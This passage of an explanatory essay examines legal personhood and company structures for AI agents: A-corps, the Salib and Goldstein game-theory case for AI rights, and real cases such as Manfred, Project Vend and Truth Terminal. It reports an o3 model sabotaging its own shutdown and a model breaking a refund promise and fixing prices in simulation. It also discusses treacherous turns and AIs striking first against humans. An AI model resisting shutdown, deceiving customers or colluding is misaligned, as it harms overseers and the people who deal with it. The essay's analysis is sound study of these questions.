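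Copying does not multiply money, either. If the trading program makes 1,000 copies of itself and divides the $40,000 equally among them, each copy gets $40. But copies help where a rule gives something to each legal person. Suppose a country exempts the first $10,000 of every person's yearly profit from tax. An AI that earns $40 million a year could avoid the tax altogether by spreading its work evenly over 4,000 copies.

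Human-owned businesses can try to reduce their taxes by splitting into subsidiaries, and tax authorities can respond by treating companies with the same owner as one. Copies of an AI with no owner would fall outside such a rule. They might not need to coordinate, because identical programs tend to make similar choices. Lawmakers could write a new rule that grouped AIs by the model they run on.

Ownerless companies can multiply too, but each one requires a filing and usually a fee, so the state can count them and has a chance to refuse. Whether formal personhood for AI would preserve that control depends on how an AI acquires it. A statute could require registration, as it does for companies. But if AIs of a certain kind became legal persons automatically, as humans do at birth, anyone who copied such a program would create a new legal person without needing official approval.

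The law could instead treat all the copies as one person. They would share a single tax exemption and wealth cap. They would also share their debts, so a customer cheated by one copy could collect from the others' earnings.

### Many small fortunes

One worry is that AI systems' combined assets could become large enough to sway markets and politics, even if no single AI were rich enough to attract attention.

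Legal personhood could let AI systems accumulate wealth through inheritance. In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), the legal scholar Inyoung Cheong asks whether the state should let people marry AI companions. Marriage carries legal rights that include joint property and inheritance without a will. Her fictional example is Brad, a bestselling novelist in his sixties who has no contact with his only brother and has a superintelligent companion priced at five million dollars. If the law treated the companion as his spouse, it could inherit from him by default. A million companions that each inherited $200,000 would together hold $200 billion.

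Cheong also points out that the manufacturer remains part of the relationship. It supplies the model, decides what the companion may say, and can alter or shut down companions on a large scale. If those companions owned property, one software update might change how all of them spent it. Their wealth would then behave like a single fund, and the company's managers would be best placed to control it. This would seriously concentrate power, but much of that power would be in human hands.

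People can already leave money to a trust or company that an AI manages, and an ownerless LLC could receive a bequest. If people could legally marry an AI, it would also inherit by default from spouses who never made a will. Cheong rejects marriage to AI even on the assumption that the AI is safe and reliable. She would prefer targeted rights for the needs these relationships create, and lawmakers could grant many of those rights without letting the AI own anything.

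Influence over markets doesn't require ownership. Chesterman mentions the flash crash, in which automated trading wiped a trillion dollars from markets in minutes. The programs owned none of the shares they sold. If millions of investors let copies of one model trade for them, its choices could move prices while every share still belonged to a human or a company. Ownership would matter afterwards, because investors can withdraw their own money from a program they no longer trust, but not money that belongs to the program.

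### From business rights to wider ones

Lawmakers could avoid most of these dangers by granting a narrow status and keeping it narrow, but Hoel and Aguirre doubt that lawmakers would manage to do so.

Hoel argues that if a state let an AI run a company, as Delaware is considering, the AI would inherit all the company's rights. Over several centuries, companies have acquired many of the rights of persons. In the United States, they may spend money on elections, for example by giving to super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. People find it much easier to think of an AI as human than to think of a company that way, and an AI can argue its own case. Some AIs would therefore use their first rights to press for more, until they had every right a human has.

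"Inherits" is too strong. A chief executive decides what her company gives to a super PAC, but the right to give belongs to the company, and its owners can dismiss her. Hoel and Aguirre themselves describe Delaware's proposed entity as having a single member. If that member is a human or a human-owned company, it could ordinarily replace the AI too. "Inherits" would fit only a company with no owner, where nobody can remove the AI.

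Lawmakers who grant AIs some legal rights may be unable to stop there, because courts can extend those rights. Brakel distinguishes the "thin" personhood of companies from the "thick" personhood of citizens, and says the thin kind stops well short of free speech. In the United States, however, companies do have free speech rights. The Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that the government may not restrict companies' independent spending on elections, and Congress cannot reverse a constitutional ruling with an ordinary statute. If a state created an AI company for purely commercial reasons, courts might give the company political rights as well. But the Court described companies as associations of citizens, so a judge could decide that a company with no citizens in it should be treated differently.

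Precedent could have the same effect. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, observes that law develops by analogy, and thinks lawyers could build a plausible argument for AI personhood from existing cases. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, notes that supporters of AI rights often present AI personhood as the next stage in a long expansion that has already reached companies and trees. Chesterman writes that if one country gave AI systems legal personality, others would probably recognise it, so a country might have to deal with AI persons that its own legislature never approved.

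Companies run by humans already exert some of this pressure. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) gives examples from recent lawsuits. When the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy sued Character.AI over his suicide, the company argued that users had a First Amendment right to receive its chatbot's words. Elon Musk's xAI told a federal court in Colorado that the outputs of its chatbot Grok are protected speech. Neither argument requires the chatbot to be a person. The argument about users' rights doesn't depend on who or what is speaking, so a ban on AI personhood would not defeat it. But courts can also resist that argument. Judge Anne Conway did not accept it in the Character.AI case in May 2025.

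The history of other legal persons is somewhat reassuring. The Dutch East India Company received personhood in 1602, and companies still cannot vote in national elections. Personhood for rivers has not led to claims for more rights. Hoel can reply that rivers and companies can't plead for themselves, which makes his claim about persuasion the most important step in the argument. Brakel reports that over a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet after Anthropic retired the model, so some people form attachments to AI that companies rarely inspire. Polling shows that they are a small minority for now. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four US states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood, but they call this situation unstable.

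The slide seems most likely for rights that courts have already given to companies, such as political speech, and least likely for the right to vote, which would require a deliberate political decision. Rejecting formal personhood wouldn't remove the risk, because the slide Hoel describes starts with a company run by an AI.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues that the same company would be a useful experiment. It notes that the state bans don't address whether a non-person may run a corporation, so somebody might set one up to find out whether legal incentives affect how an AI behaves. A legislature could make the experiment safer by limiting the number of companies and setting an expiry date for the law. The experiment would be easier to end after two years, with fifty companies, than after twenty years, when thousands of people earned their living from them.

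### What Hoel and Aguirre would do instead

Hoel and Aguirre would require every AI system to be controlled by a natural person. This would address Bayern's point that an AI with an ownerless LLC can do without formal personhood, because it would rule out both. It would still allow AI in business. Hoel wants rights to stay with conscious humans and the organisations they form, and says those organisations can include AI.

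They also want governments to register AI systems and the systems' decisions to be readable by humans in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. Some of their opponents also want AIs registered, and support personhood because it would achieve this. But governments register cars without treating them as persons, and they could do the same with AI.

Their most unusual recommendation is "qualiaphobic" AI, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Hoel's *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* sets out three approaches. Engineers might alter a model so that popular theories of consciousness no longer apply to it, make its design more like something almost nobody thinks is conscious, such as a lookup table, or break up any experience it might have. In *Anima, Bicameral*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that such plans can work. A table with an answer to every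 possible prompt would be impossibly large, and the parts of a model that most resemble the machinery of consciousness also help it reason.

Even if the engineering succeeded, it would mainly remove the moral case for AI rights. The commercial case for letting an AI hold property doesn't depend on consciousness, since a trading program could reinvest the $40,000 just as well without it.

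## The view that personhood would make AI power visible and easier to restrain

Hoel and Aguirre want governments to register AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) also calls for registration, but it starts from the fact that it is often unclear what counts as one AI, which is a problem for any register.

In their example, set in 2030, a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The logs show an agent that nobody recognises, and the open-source agents no longer exist. Before a court can decide who should pay, somebody has to work out which AI did it,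 and there might be one AI involved, eighteen or several dozen.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues describe two kinds of AI identity. Thin identity ties each act of an AI to a human who can answer for it, much as banks check who is opening an account. Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent with stable and coherent goals from another, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. By "goals" they mean only that a system tends to behave in ways that bring about certain results, so it need not be conscious or feel anything.

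Thin identity is not enough when humans can't control everything their agents do. People use agents so that they don't have to approve every step, and even a careful owner may be unable to foresee a harmful step. The owner may also be abroad, dead or broke. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. It may be right to hold Walmart liable, for instance if a manager ignored the warning signs, but it would be perverse if the law could never punish the employee, who knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out.

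Punishing an agent requires knowing what counts as part of it. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either does. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can take them. A judge would have to punish Betty in the first case and both twins in the second. Copies of an AI could be like either pair, and nobody can reliably tell which by examining the model.

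### How an A-corp works

Their solution is the A-corp. The developer would form one with her $40,000 and record herself in a public registry as its owner. She would then give her trading program the company's master key, a secret code that produces digital signatures. A bank or customer could use the matching public key in the registry to check in a fraction of a second that a signature is genuine. Web browsers check a site's certificate in much the same way.

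Only a signed act binds the A-corp, so if the program orders $500 of market data without a signature, the A-corp has legally bought nothing. With a valid signature, the A-corp owes the $500 and can't object that the order came from a minor copy that exceeded its instructions. An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability for what an employee does outside her job, but the law would recognise no employees inside an A-corp.

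The program can also issue weaker keys, called tokens. One copy might get a token to read prices, another to spend up to $100 on data, and another to trade until Friday. If the registry publishes these limits, the seller's software can automatically reject a $150 order. Today a seller dealing with a company's agent may have to worry about the terms of the operating agreement or what the board approved.

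By default the developer would have limited liability, as she would with an LLC. She could lose it by mixing the company's money with her own, and it would not cover wrongdoing she ordered. Arbel and colleagues hope this protection will encourage owners to register, and they would reconsider it if it proved too generous.

The A-corp is an AI-run company with a human owner, which people can already set up. The company is a legal person, but the AI that runs it is not. The scheme mainly adds a public record of ownership and a way to check a program's authority. The AI still has no property of its own for the scheme to make more secure.

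Signatures work best for contracts and payments, where the other party can ask for one. The agent that got into the defence contractor's network didn't need a signature, because the router accepted a default password. A-corps would help in such a case only if the agent had left a signed record somewhere else, most likely where it bought its computing power. Arbel and colleagues see access to computing power as a point where governments could enforce the rules.

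### Why an AI would guard its resources

Safety researchers have long argued, usually as a warning, that an AI with almost any goal will try to acquire resources, because resources help with almost everything. Arbel and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion, which they call the resource constraint thesis. If an AI needs resources to achieve anything, whoever can take those resources away has some influence over what it does. Computing power matters most, because an AI cannot run without it, and with more of it can run more copies and reason for longer.

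They expect this to produce thick identity without anyone having to define it. An AI manager that holds the master key gains by sharing some authority, because a thousand copies can do more than one copy can. But if it gives full authority to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend the company's money on something else, and the manager has no legal remedy. So a competent manager would give broad authority only to AIs it had good reason to think shared its goals, and would give the rest tokens that grant only narrow authority.

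Suppose the manager is a copy of the model Claude told to book its user a flight to Istanbul, and another copy has been told to book a flight to Copenhagen. The manager can't be sure whether the second copy will cooperate or try to redirect the trip. It might let the second copy compare taxi prices at first, and give it more authority later. A company run this way would come to pursue one fairly consistent set of goals. If a court then made the company pay damages for cheating a customer, it would have less money for those goals, and the AIs with the most authority would have the most reason to stop the company from cheating again.

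Arbel and colleagues write that A-corps "create markets for personal identity". They expect companies whose managers share keys with the wrong AIs to waste their assets, run out of computing power and disappear, while better-organised ones survive.

This is an ingenious way around a hard philosophical problem, but being coherent is different from obeying the law. Competition removes companies that lose money, and a company that is rarely caught committing fraud may make more money than an honest rival. The argument therefore holds only if courts and regulators catch enough wrongdoing to make it unprofitable.

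There is little evidence on how AI systems respond to legal penalties. Arbel and colleagues invite sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models face changing legal incentives. They also cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt said that no other copy existed. This suggests that the existence of copies affects how some models behave, which matters for thick identity. The tests don't show that the threat of paying damages would make a model take more care with a customer's money.

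### Why registration would have to be compulsory

Some businesses would ask for A-corp credentials even if no law required them. A lender, for example, wants to know that the borrower will still exist when the loan falls due. But Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption would leave large gaps. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to ask for its credentials. A dishonest agent could present false ones. Money launderers and buyers of illegal goods prefer partners whom nobody can trace. Other businesses would rather not ask, because checking costs money and not knowing gives them an excuse.

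Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require AI agents to use a registered A-corp for any economically significant act in public, and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm, and unregistered agents might lose access to the financial system. A milder law could cover only risky fields such as finance, health care and driving. The proposal is less clear about privacy. It says a shop need not learn the owner's name in an ordinary sale, just as it need not learn whose credit card number it accepts, but this is hard to reconcile with a public record of owners.

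LoPucki warned that companies run by algorithms would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that a large country can set conditions for selling to its customers or buying its computing power, wherever the company is registered. They admit that international coordination would be slow.

The need for compulsion weakens the case for a new kind of company. A government could require registration without creating a legal person, as it does with cars, and that would be enough for thin identity. A company becomes useful for thick identity because it has assets that the AI depends on and a court can take, but an ordinary LLC run by an AI has such assets too.

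### Treacherous turns and AI oligarchy

Safety researchers call it a treacherous turn when an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to do what it likes. An A-corp might make this easier by giving the AI money it would otherwise struggle to collect. Arbel and colleagues reply that an AI with bad goals would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways, and that officials can legally monitor an A-corp and confiscate its assets. But an AI planning a treacherous turn will, by definition, give officials no reason to confiscate its assets until it is too late.

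They also reply, more convincingly, that an AI has less to gain from a risky rebellion if it can make steady progress towards its goals through lawful business. This incentive would work on an AI that is content with moderate wealth or expects a rebellion to fail. It would work less well on an AI that always wants more, since the same business would also pay for the rebellion.

Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to restrain each other. Thousands of companies that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop one that threatened the legal order. This depends on the companies having different goals. If most of them run the same model, they may all turn against the legal order at once. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could require variety in how developers train models. They don't claim that A-corps would solve the whole problem of AI systems with bad goals.

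Another objection is that successful A-corps would come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that if AI does a large share of the work under present arrangements, the returns may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lost their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors.

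This is a fair reply to anyone who blames A-corps for inequality that AI would cause anyway. It also fits the A-corp well, since humans would own the shares and have a legal claim to the profits. But the remedies require governments that still answer to voters and can stand up to rich companies, which people who fear AI influence doubt we will have.

### Why each side might strike first

An A-corp leaves the AI with an owner. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, proposes letting very capable AIs themselves hold property, make contracts and bring tort claims (lawsuits over wrongs such as fraud or damage to property). The article defends these rights with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

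The conflict begins with ownership. Suppose an AI company owns a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and could replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The company has a reason to switch off or reprogram the first system. If that system is capable enough to foresee this, it has a reason to resist, because its present goals would otherwise go unmet. Its resistance gives the company, and perhaps the government, more reason to act quickly.

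According to the article, this puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides prefer peace to a war, but each does better by attacking whatever the other does. A prisoner's dilemma ranks the outcomes like this:

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | Second best for both | Worst for humans, best for the AI |
| **Humans attack** | Best for humans, worst for the AI | Third best for both |

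Attacking gets humans their best result if the AI stays peaceful and avoids their worst if it attacks. The AI faces the same choice, so both sides attack and each gets its third-best result. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

The article argues that threatening to punish the AI would achieve little because the AI already expects to be switched off. Promising not to shut it down arbitrarily would not be much better, because the AI could foresee that humans might break the promise as AI systems became more powerful. The AI would also gain about as much from this protection as humans would lose, so humans would have a lasting reason to take it back.

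### What trade is meant to change

Contracts can make both sides better off. The article's example is an AI that gives humans a cure for a deadly cancer in exchange for computing power, which it can use for its own goals. Courts couldn't enforce a contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, and billions of these bargains together might be worth more than a victory that ended all trade. The AI needs property rights to keep what it earns and tort rights to protect it. According to the article, political rights such as voting are probably unnecessary.

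To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose disempowering humans is worth 100 to an AI, and each year of trade is worth 10. If there is a 5% chance each year that trade will end for good, the AI can expect 20 years of it, worth 200, so peace is the better choice. If the chance is 15%, it can expect fewer than seven years, worth about 67, so attacking is better. The AI's choice therefore depends largely on whether it believes its rights will last. The article argues that humans would also profit from the trade, which would give them a reason to keep honouring those rights.

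If the gains from trade are large enough, mutual peace becomes the best outcome for both sides, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. But a side that stays peaceful while the other attacks gains nothing from trade. If that is still the worst outcome, a side that expects an attack should strike first, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium alongside peace. Legal rights would give both sides a reason to prefer peace, but each would also need to trust that the other preferred it.

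The article points to human experience for support. Countries that depend on each other economically seem less likely to fight, and countries that respect the economic rights of minorities tend to have less internal conflict. Trade does not always prevent war, however, as Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

The theory also depends on humans having something to sell. The article relies partly on comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth buying something you could make better yourself. An AI that earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs loses money if it spends an hour on paperwork that a human would do for $30. But the AI might start another copy to do the paperwork. Humans would keep the work only while the computing power for that copy was worth more in another use than the human's wage. The article predicts that this will remain true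 for longer than many people think, but doesn't say it will last forever.

Treating humanity as a single player also hides a conflict between humans. A company that could replace its 40% system with an 80% one might want to do so even if everyone else would gain by trading with the 40% system, because the company paid to train that system and would lose the earnings from it. The AI's rights would therefore have to bind its own developer, a much bigger legal change than the A-corp.

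### Brensing's two companies

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, proposes a structure meant to work under existing European company law. A human controls a holding company, which owns and directs an operating company that an AI runs day to day. The operating company holds the assets and makes the contracts, but the holding company can veto its decisions or shut it down. Brensing favours Cyprus or Malta because a company there can serve as another company's director.

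The articles of association would commit half of the net profit to research, legal work and political advocacy, including work towards the possible recognition of artificial entities. The operating company would keep the other half to cover its needs and expand its capabilities. It would publish quarterly reports and have an annual outside audit. A crime or a serious security breach would automatically suspend the AI's control, and persistent lack of revenue or several well-founded complaints would lead to a review. If the operating company closed, its remaining assets would go to the same purposes.

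If the developer's trading business made $8,000 in a year under these rules, $4,000 would go to the causes, $4,000 would go back into the business, and she would get nothing. This is close to what Hoel and Aguirre fear, because the company would reinvest what it kept and pay for campaigns that might win AIs more rights. A human could still close the company, but Brensing presents the structure as a basis for cooperation between humans and AIs, not as a way for humans to stay in control. He expects that a holding company that shut the AI down arbitrarily would damage its own reputation and perhaps face legal consequences.

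Brensing argues that responsibility for an AI's acts is now spread across developers, operators and data suppliers, and that the operating company would give a victim one obvious defendant. He also says the holding company would bear ultimate liability. But limited liability would ordinarily protect both the holding company and the human behind it, and Brensing relies on courts to set it aside when someone abuses it. A written guarantee from the holding company would be more dependable, as long as the company had the money to pay.

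The only legal persons on the AI side would be companies, despite the paper's subtitle, *Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument*. Brensing describes a pilot in Cyprus as under development, so nobody yet knows how a creditor or regulator would treat such a company.

### Enough to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that an AI without rights has nothing to lose, so penalties can't deter it. This is too strong. If the developer's program behaves as though its goal were to trade well, a judgment that empties the company's account hinders that goal, whoever owns the account. An AI-run LLC therefore already provides some of the deterrence the article calls for.

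But the owner can make that deterrence much weaker. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's private goals might take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends and wind it up. An AI that expects this has little reason to protect the company's money for its own long-term purposes. They suggest that an owner might pay a successful AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals, but this would be at the owner's discretion. An AI that owned the money outright would have a more secure stake, but the developer couldn't stop a reckless trade or take the money back.

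Financial penalties also deter an AI only if it needs money for its goals. An AI that exists for an hour to finish one task has no use for money two years later, when a court awards damages. In an A-corp, a longer-lived manager would have reason to supervise such an agent. But an AI with a single destructive aim may need only enough money to achieve it, and an AI that runs on stolen computing power may not need a company at all. A penalty that would deter a trading program might not deter either of them.

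The amount the A-corp has to lose also matters. Suppose it could gain $10,000 from a fraud, with a one-in-twenty chance of getting caught and losing everything. If it has $40,000 of its own, it risks $50,000 including the takings, for an expected loss of $2,500. The fraud is therefore profitable, leaving aside the value of future business. It would stop being profitable only if the company had more than about $190,000 of its own. The developer could deposit the missing $150,000 as a bond, which would protect customers and give her a strong reason to watch the program, but she would then bear most of the loss.

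An AI must therefore be fairly rich for the threat of losses to deter it, and the critics fear rich AIs. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different amounts in mind. An A-corp with $190,000 has enough to lose to make this fraud unprofitable, but very little influence over anyone. An extra billion dollars would not deter this fraud any further, but it would pay for many lawyers and lobbyists. Larger frauds would need larger stakes, so no single cap would suit every business.

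Arbel and colleagues mention that voters could tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthy behaviour. This would keep most new A-corps from becoming powerful before anyone knew how they behaved. But small A-corps have the least to lose, so regulators would have to watch them closely in their early years. An AI that was only pretending to be trustworthy would also earn permission to grow.

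## What AI agents have managed to own and run so far

The A-corp is still only a proposal, but people have already put AI agents in charge of shops, bank accounts and crypto wallets. These cases roughly test the claim that an AI can gain economic power without legal status. The important facts in each case are who held legal title to the money, who could have stopped the agent, how much money was involved, and whether anyone besides the agent's makers confirms what happened.

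### Manfred's company

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a small project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company by itself. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells services to crypto developers, gives the fullest account. Manfred completed a US tax form and received an Employer Identification Number (EIN), which the Internal Revenue Service uses to identify a business. It then opened an insured bank account in the company's name and set up a crypto wallet. According to the post, no human signed the founding documents.

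But a company comes into existence when a state accepts its founding papers, not when it gets an EIN. Neither BlockEden.xyz nor Claw Times, a news site about AI agents, names the state, the registered agent or the company's legal owner. Both sites call the company an LLC, while Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, called it a corporation. Claw Times adds that the LLC "belongs to the agent itself", which cannot be right, because Manfred isn't a legal person.

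The accounts also conflict about what humans did. Claw Times says the law allows an AI to incorporate a company as long as a human co-signs the first filing, and the blog Rentier Digital says that "Conder filled a form". BlockEden.xyz explains that the tax form requires a "responsible party", a natural person with a taxpayer number who has ultimate control over the business. Either somebody named a human, in which case Manfred is not the controller on record, or the form was inaccurate.

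The first possibility seems much more likely. ClawBank says that ownership and tax rules still apply where required, and Griffin (2026) notes in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* that a human developer is behind the project. BlockEden.xyz expects the company to file a partnership or S-corporation tax return in 2027, but a single-member LLC files neither by default. Its profit goes on the owner's return, so the IRS will want to know who the owner is.

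None of these reports gives a bank balance or any revenue. Conder said in an interview that the trading feature wasn't ready and might arrive by the end of the month. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* sensibly calls the story a claim. Software quite plausibly filled in the forms, since they are short and online. But without the state filing, nobody outside ClawBank can tell who owns the company or who has the power to dismiss Manfred. A post on Manfred's X account said that Manfred did not need permission to exist, but the company needed a state to register it, and the bank could have turned it away.

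An earlier and even weaker claim dates from February 2026, when supporters of a crypto token called TIBBIR announced that an agent had launched a company "with its own money". Sci-Tech Today's *AI Agent Spins Up Fully Onchain Company in TIBBIR* traces this to a post on X and doesn't give the amount of money involved. The "company" consists of programs on a blockchain that collect fees and hold funds. It isn't legally a company unless somebody registered it, and the article mentions no registration.

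### Shops run by language models

Experiments with small shops are better documented, partly because the people who ran them were willing to publish embarrassing results. In spring 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend and the shopkeeper Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office's messaging system, while staff from Andon Labs filled the fridge.

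By Anthropic's account, the business was worth about $1,000 at the start and less than $800 a month or so later. Claudius, the AI agent running it, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to customers who asked. For a while it told people to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that a second phase, with newer models and better tools, had eliminated most of the loss-making weeks. The company had also added a second agent as chief executive, but it attributed more of the improvement to routine changes such as better records and fixed procedures.

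When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom late in 2025, the business ended up more than $1,000 in the red. It gave away a PlayStation and bought a live fish. One reporter produced forged company papers and board minutes that purported to suspend the AI chief executive's powers, and the agents accepted them. The reporters took control of the business by talking to the agents, although they had no legal right to its money. An AI that strangers can manipulate this way will struggle to build up wealth under any legal arrangement.

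Agents have done better in simulation. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000, on average, over a simulated year of running a vending machine. Some of its methods were dishonest. It promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it, and it arranged to fix prices when it competed with other agents. This is slight evidence for the worry that competition will reward profitable misconduct as well as competence, but the simulation didn't include the risk of being sued.

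Andon Labs has since opened a real shop in San Francisco with an agent called Luna as its manager. Luna recruited the staff, but Andon Labs is their legal employer. The company also took on the three-year lease, so the landlord has the tenant it needs, one it can sue for unpaid rent.

In another Anthropic experiment, Project Deal, agents traded with one another in a marketplace for 69 of the company's employees. BlockEden.xyz reports 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Because the agents were bargaining for people, this was the simplest arrangement in the dispute, a human using a software tool.

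The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* describes Kubrio, a platform on which children make films and games. Its founder, Vlad Stan, is the only employee. Every morning an agent called Stash checks the balances, refunds and failed payments and sends him a report. He plans to let it move money between accounts and pay contractors too. Stash may soon handle most of Kubrio's finances, but Stan will still approve every payment.

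These businesses all sell simple things, and most of them had patient backers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives a reason why larger businesses might be harder for agents to run. Agents improve fastest at work such as programming, where a computer can check the answer. They do worse at long-term planning, where nobody can check whether a plan was the best one and early mistakes compound. If a shop orders the wrong stock in March, the mistake may not show until June. Changing the shop's legal status would not remove this limit, though it could disappear as models improve.

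### Truth Terminal's fortune

The case involving the largest sum is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey connected to an account on X in 2024. That summer the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October someone else created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, based on a crude joke in the bot's posts, and sent some of the coins to the bot's wallet. The bot promoted the coin, whose total market value briefly passed $1 billion. Reporters called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

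The billion was the value of all GOAT coins, and the bot's wallet held a small part of them. Even that part was worth millions only on paper, because selling a large holding quickly would have pushed the price down. GOAT later lost most of its value.

Ayrey, not the bot, controlled the wallet, and he reviewed the bot's posts before they went out. He later set up a non-profit, the Truth Collective, to look after the assets for the bot's benefit. This resembles the trust described earlier, with Ayrey and his colleagues in the trustee's position, except that there is no one like the niece who could sue if they spent the money on themselves.

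Thousands of people bought a coin because the chatbot kept talking about it, and the chatbot didn't need to own any of the coins to have that influence. But the episode is poor evidence that an AI can get rich by being good at business, because the chatbot's money came from a donor and from speculators who enjoyed the joke.

| Case | Who held legal title | Who could stop the agent | Money involved | Who says so |
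|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manfred | Not published | ClawBank, which built it; the bank could freeze the account | Not published | ClawBank, through the press and BlockEden.xyz |
| Project Vend, first phase | The firms behind the experiment | Anthropic and Andon Labs | About $1,000, falling below $800 | Anthropic |
| Newsroom vending machine | The humans and firms behind it | The same | A loss of more than $1,000 | *The Wall Street Journal* |
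| Kubrio's agent, Stash | Kubrio | Its founder, who approves each payment | Not published | The Paypers |
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey, later a non-profit | Ayrey | $50,000 in bitcoin, then millions on paper | Ayrey and the press; the wallet is publicly visible |

### Where a human still has to appear

If the developer wanted her trading program to set up its own company and do all the paperwork, it could do much of the work, but at several points the law or a business would require someone other than the program.

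**Forming the company.** The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to execute an LLC's founding document and deliver it to the state. The program can draft the document, and probably submit it, but it isn't a person, so the developer or a company would have to form the LLC. Delaware also requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. LoPucki's corporation avoided this requirement by having no board, but he formed the corporation himself.

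In July 2025, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that an agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies, but probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's corporate rules. GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*, which reports her remarks, doesn't list those touches. She also asked whether the state should change this, and said officials had far more questions than answers.

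In a *Fortune* article a year later, she and John Nay recalled his earlier argument that nothing in several states' law clearly stops an AI from operating a company with no human in charge (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). This is compatible with her remark, since a human might start a company and then leave an AI to run it. Delaware's draft bill for an AI-run company would settle some of this for one type of company. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) still described the bill as a proposal in November.

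A company needs a **registered agent**, someone at a known address who will accept lawsuits and official letters. Ohio requires the agent to sign an acceptance of the job, but the work can be undemanding. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, visited a 77-year-old woman in Cheyenne, Wyoming, who was the agent for more than 350 companies. Wyoming did not require her to look into their owners' backgrounds, and she relied on the internet and her instincts. She could pass a lawsuit on to an AI-run company, but she would be unlikely to notice that an AI was running it, and it wasn't her job to stop the AI.

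The application for a federal tax number (EIN) imposes a stronger requirement because the applicant must name a "responsible party", the human who really controls the business. BlockEden.xyz also mentions the federal disclosure statute, but companies formed in the United States are now exempt from it.

**The bank account.** Banks must check the identity of the people behind a business. Meow, a San Francisco financial technology company, has gone furthest in letting agents do the paperwork. In May, its chief executive announced in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) that an agent could form a company and open an account in one conversation. Meow's *The One-Prompt Business*, apparently written earlier, said an agent could do roughly 80% of the thinking, but the filing still went through a formation service, and the tax number took another week or two to arrive.

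Even the newer version depends on a human owner. In Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, an operator proves her identity, and her parent company owns 100% of each agent's LLC. The agents send their revenue to the parent company, and the operator can dissolve the LLC, close the account and cancel the card. If the developer used this service, the program would have a company to run, but she could take the $40,000 back through her parent company at any time.

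Despite its headline, the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* explains that Meow's agents can't move money on their own by default either. Transfer limits and human approvers prevent this. Customers may be able to loosen these settings, so the settings are a weaker restraint than ownership. The developer could stop approving individual payments and still have the right to close the company.

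### Bank accounts and crypto wallets

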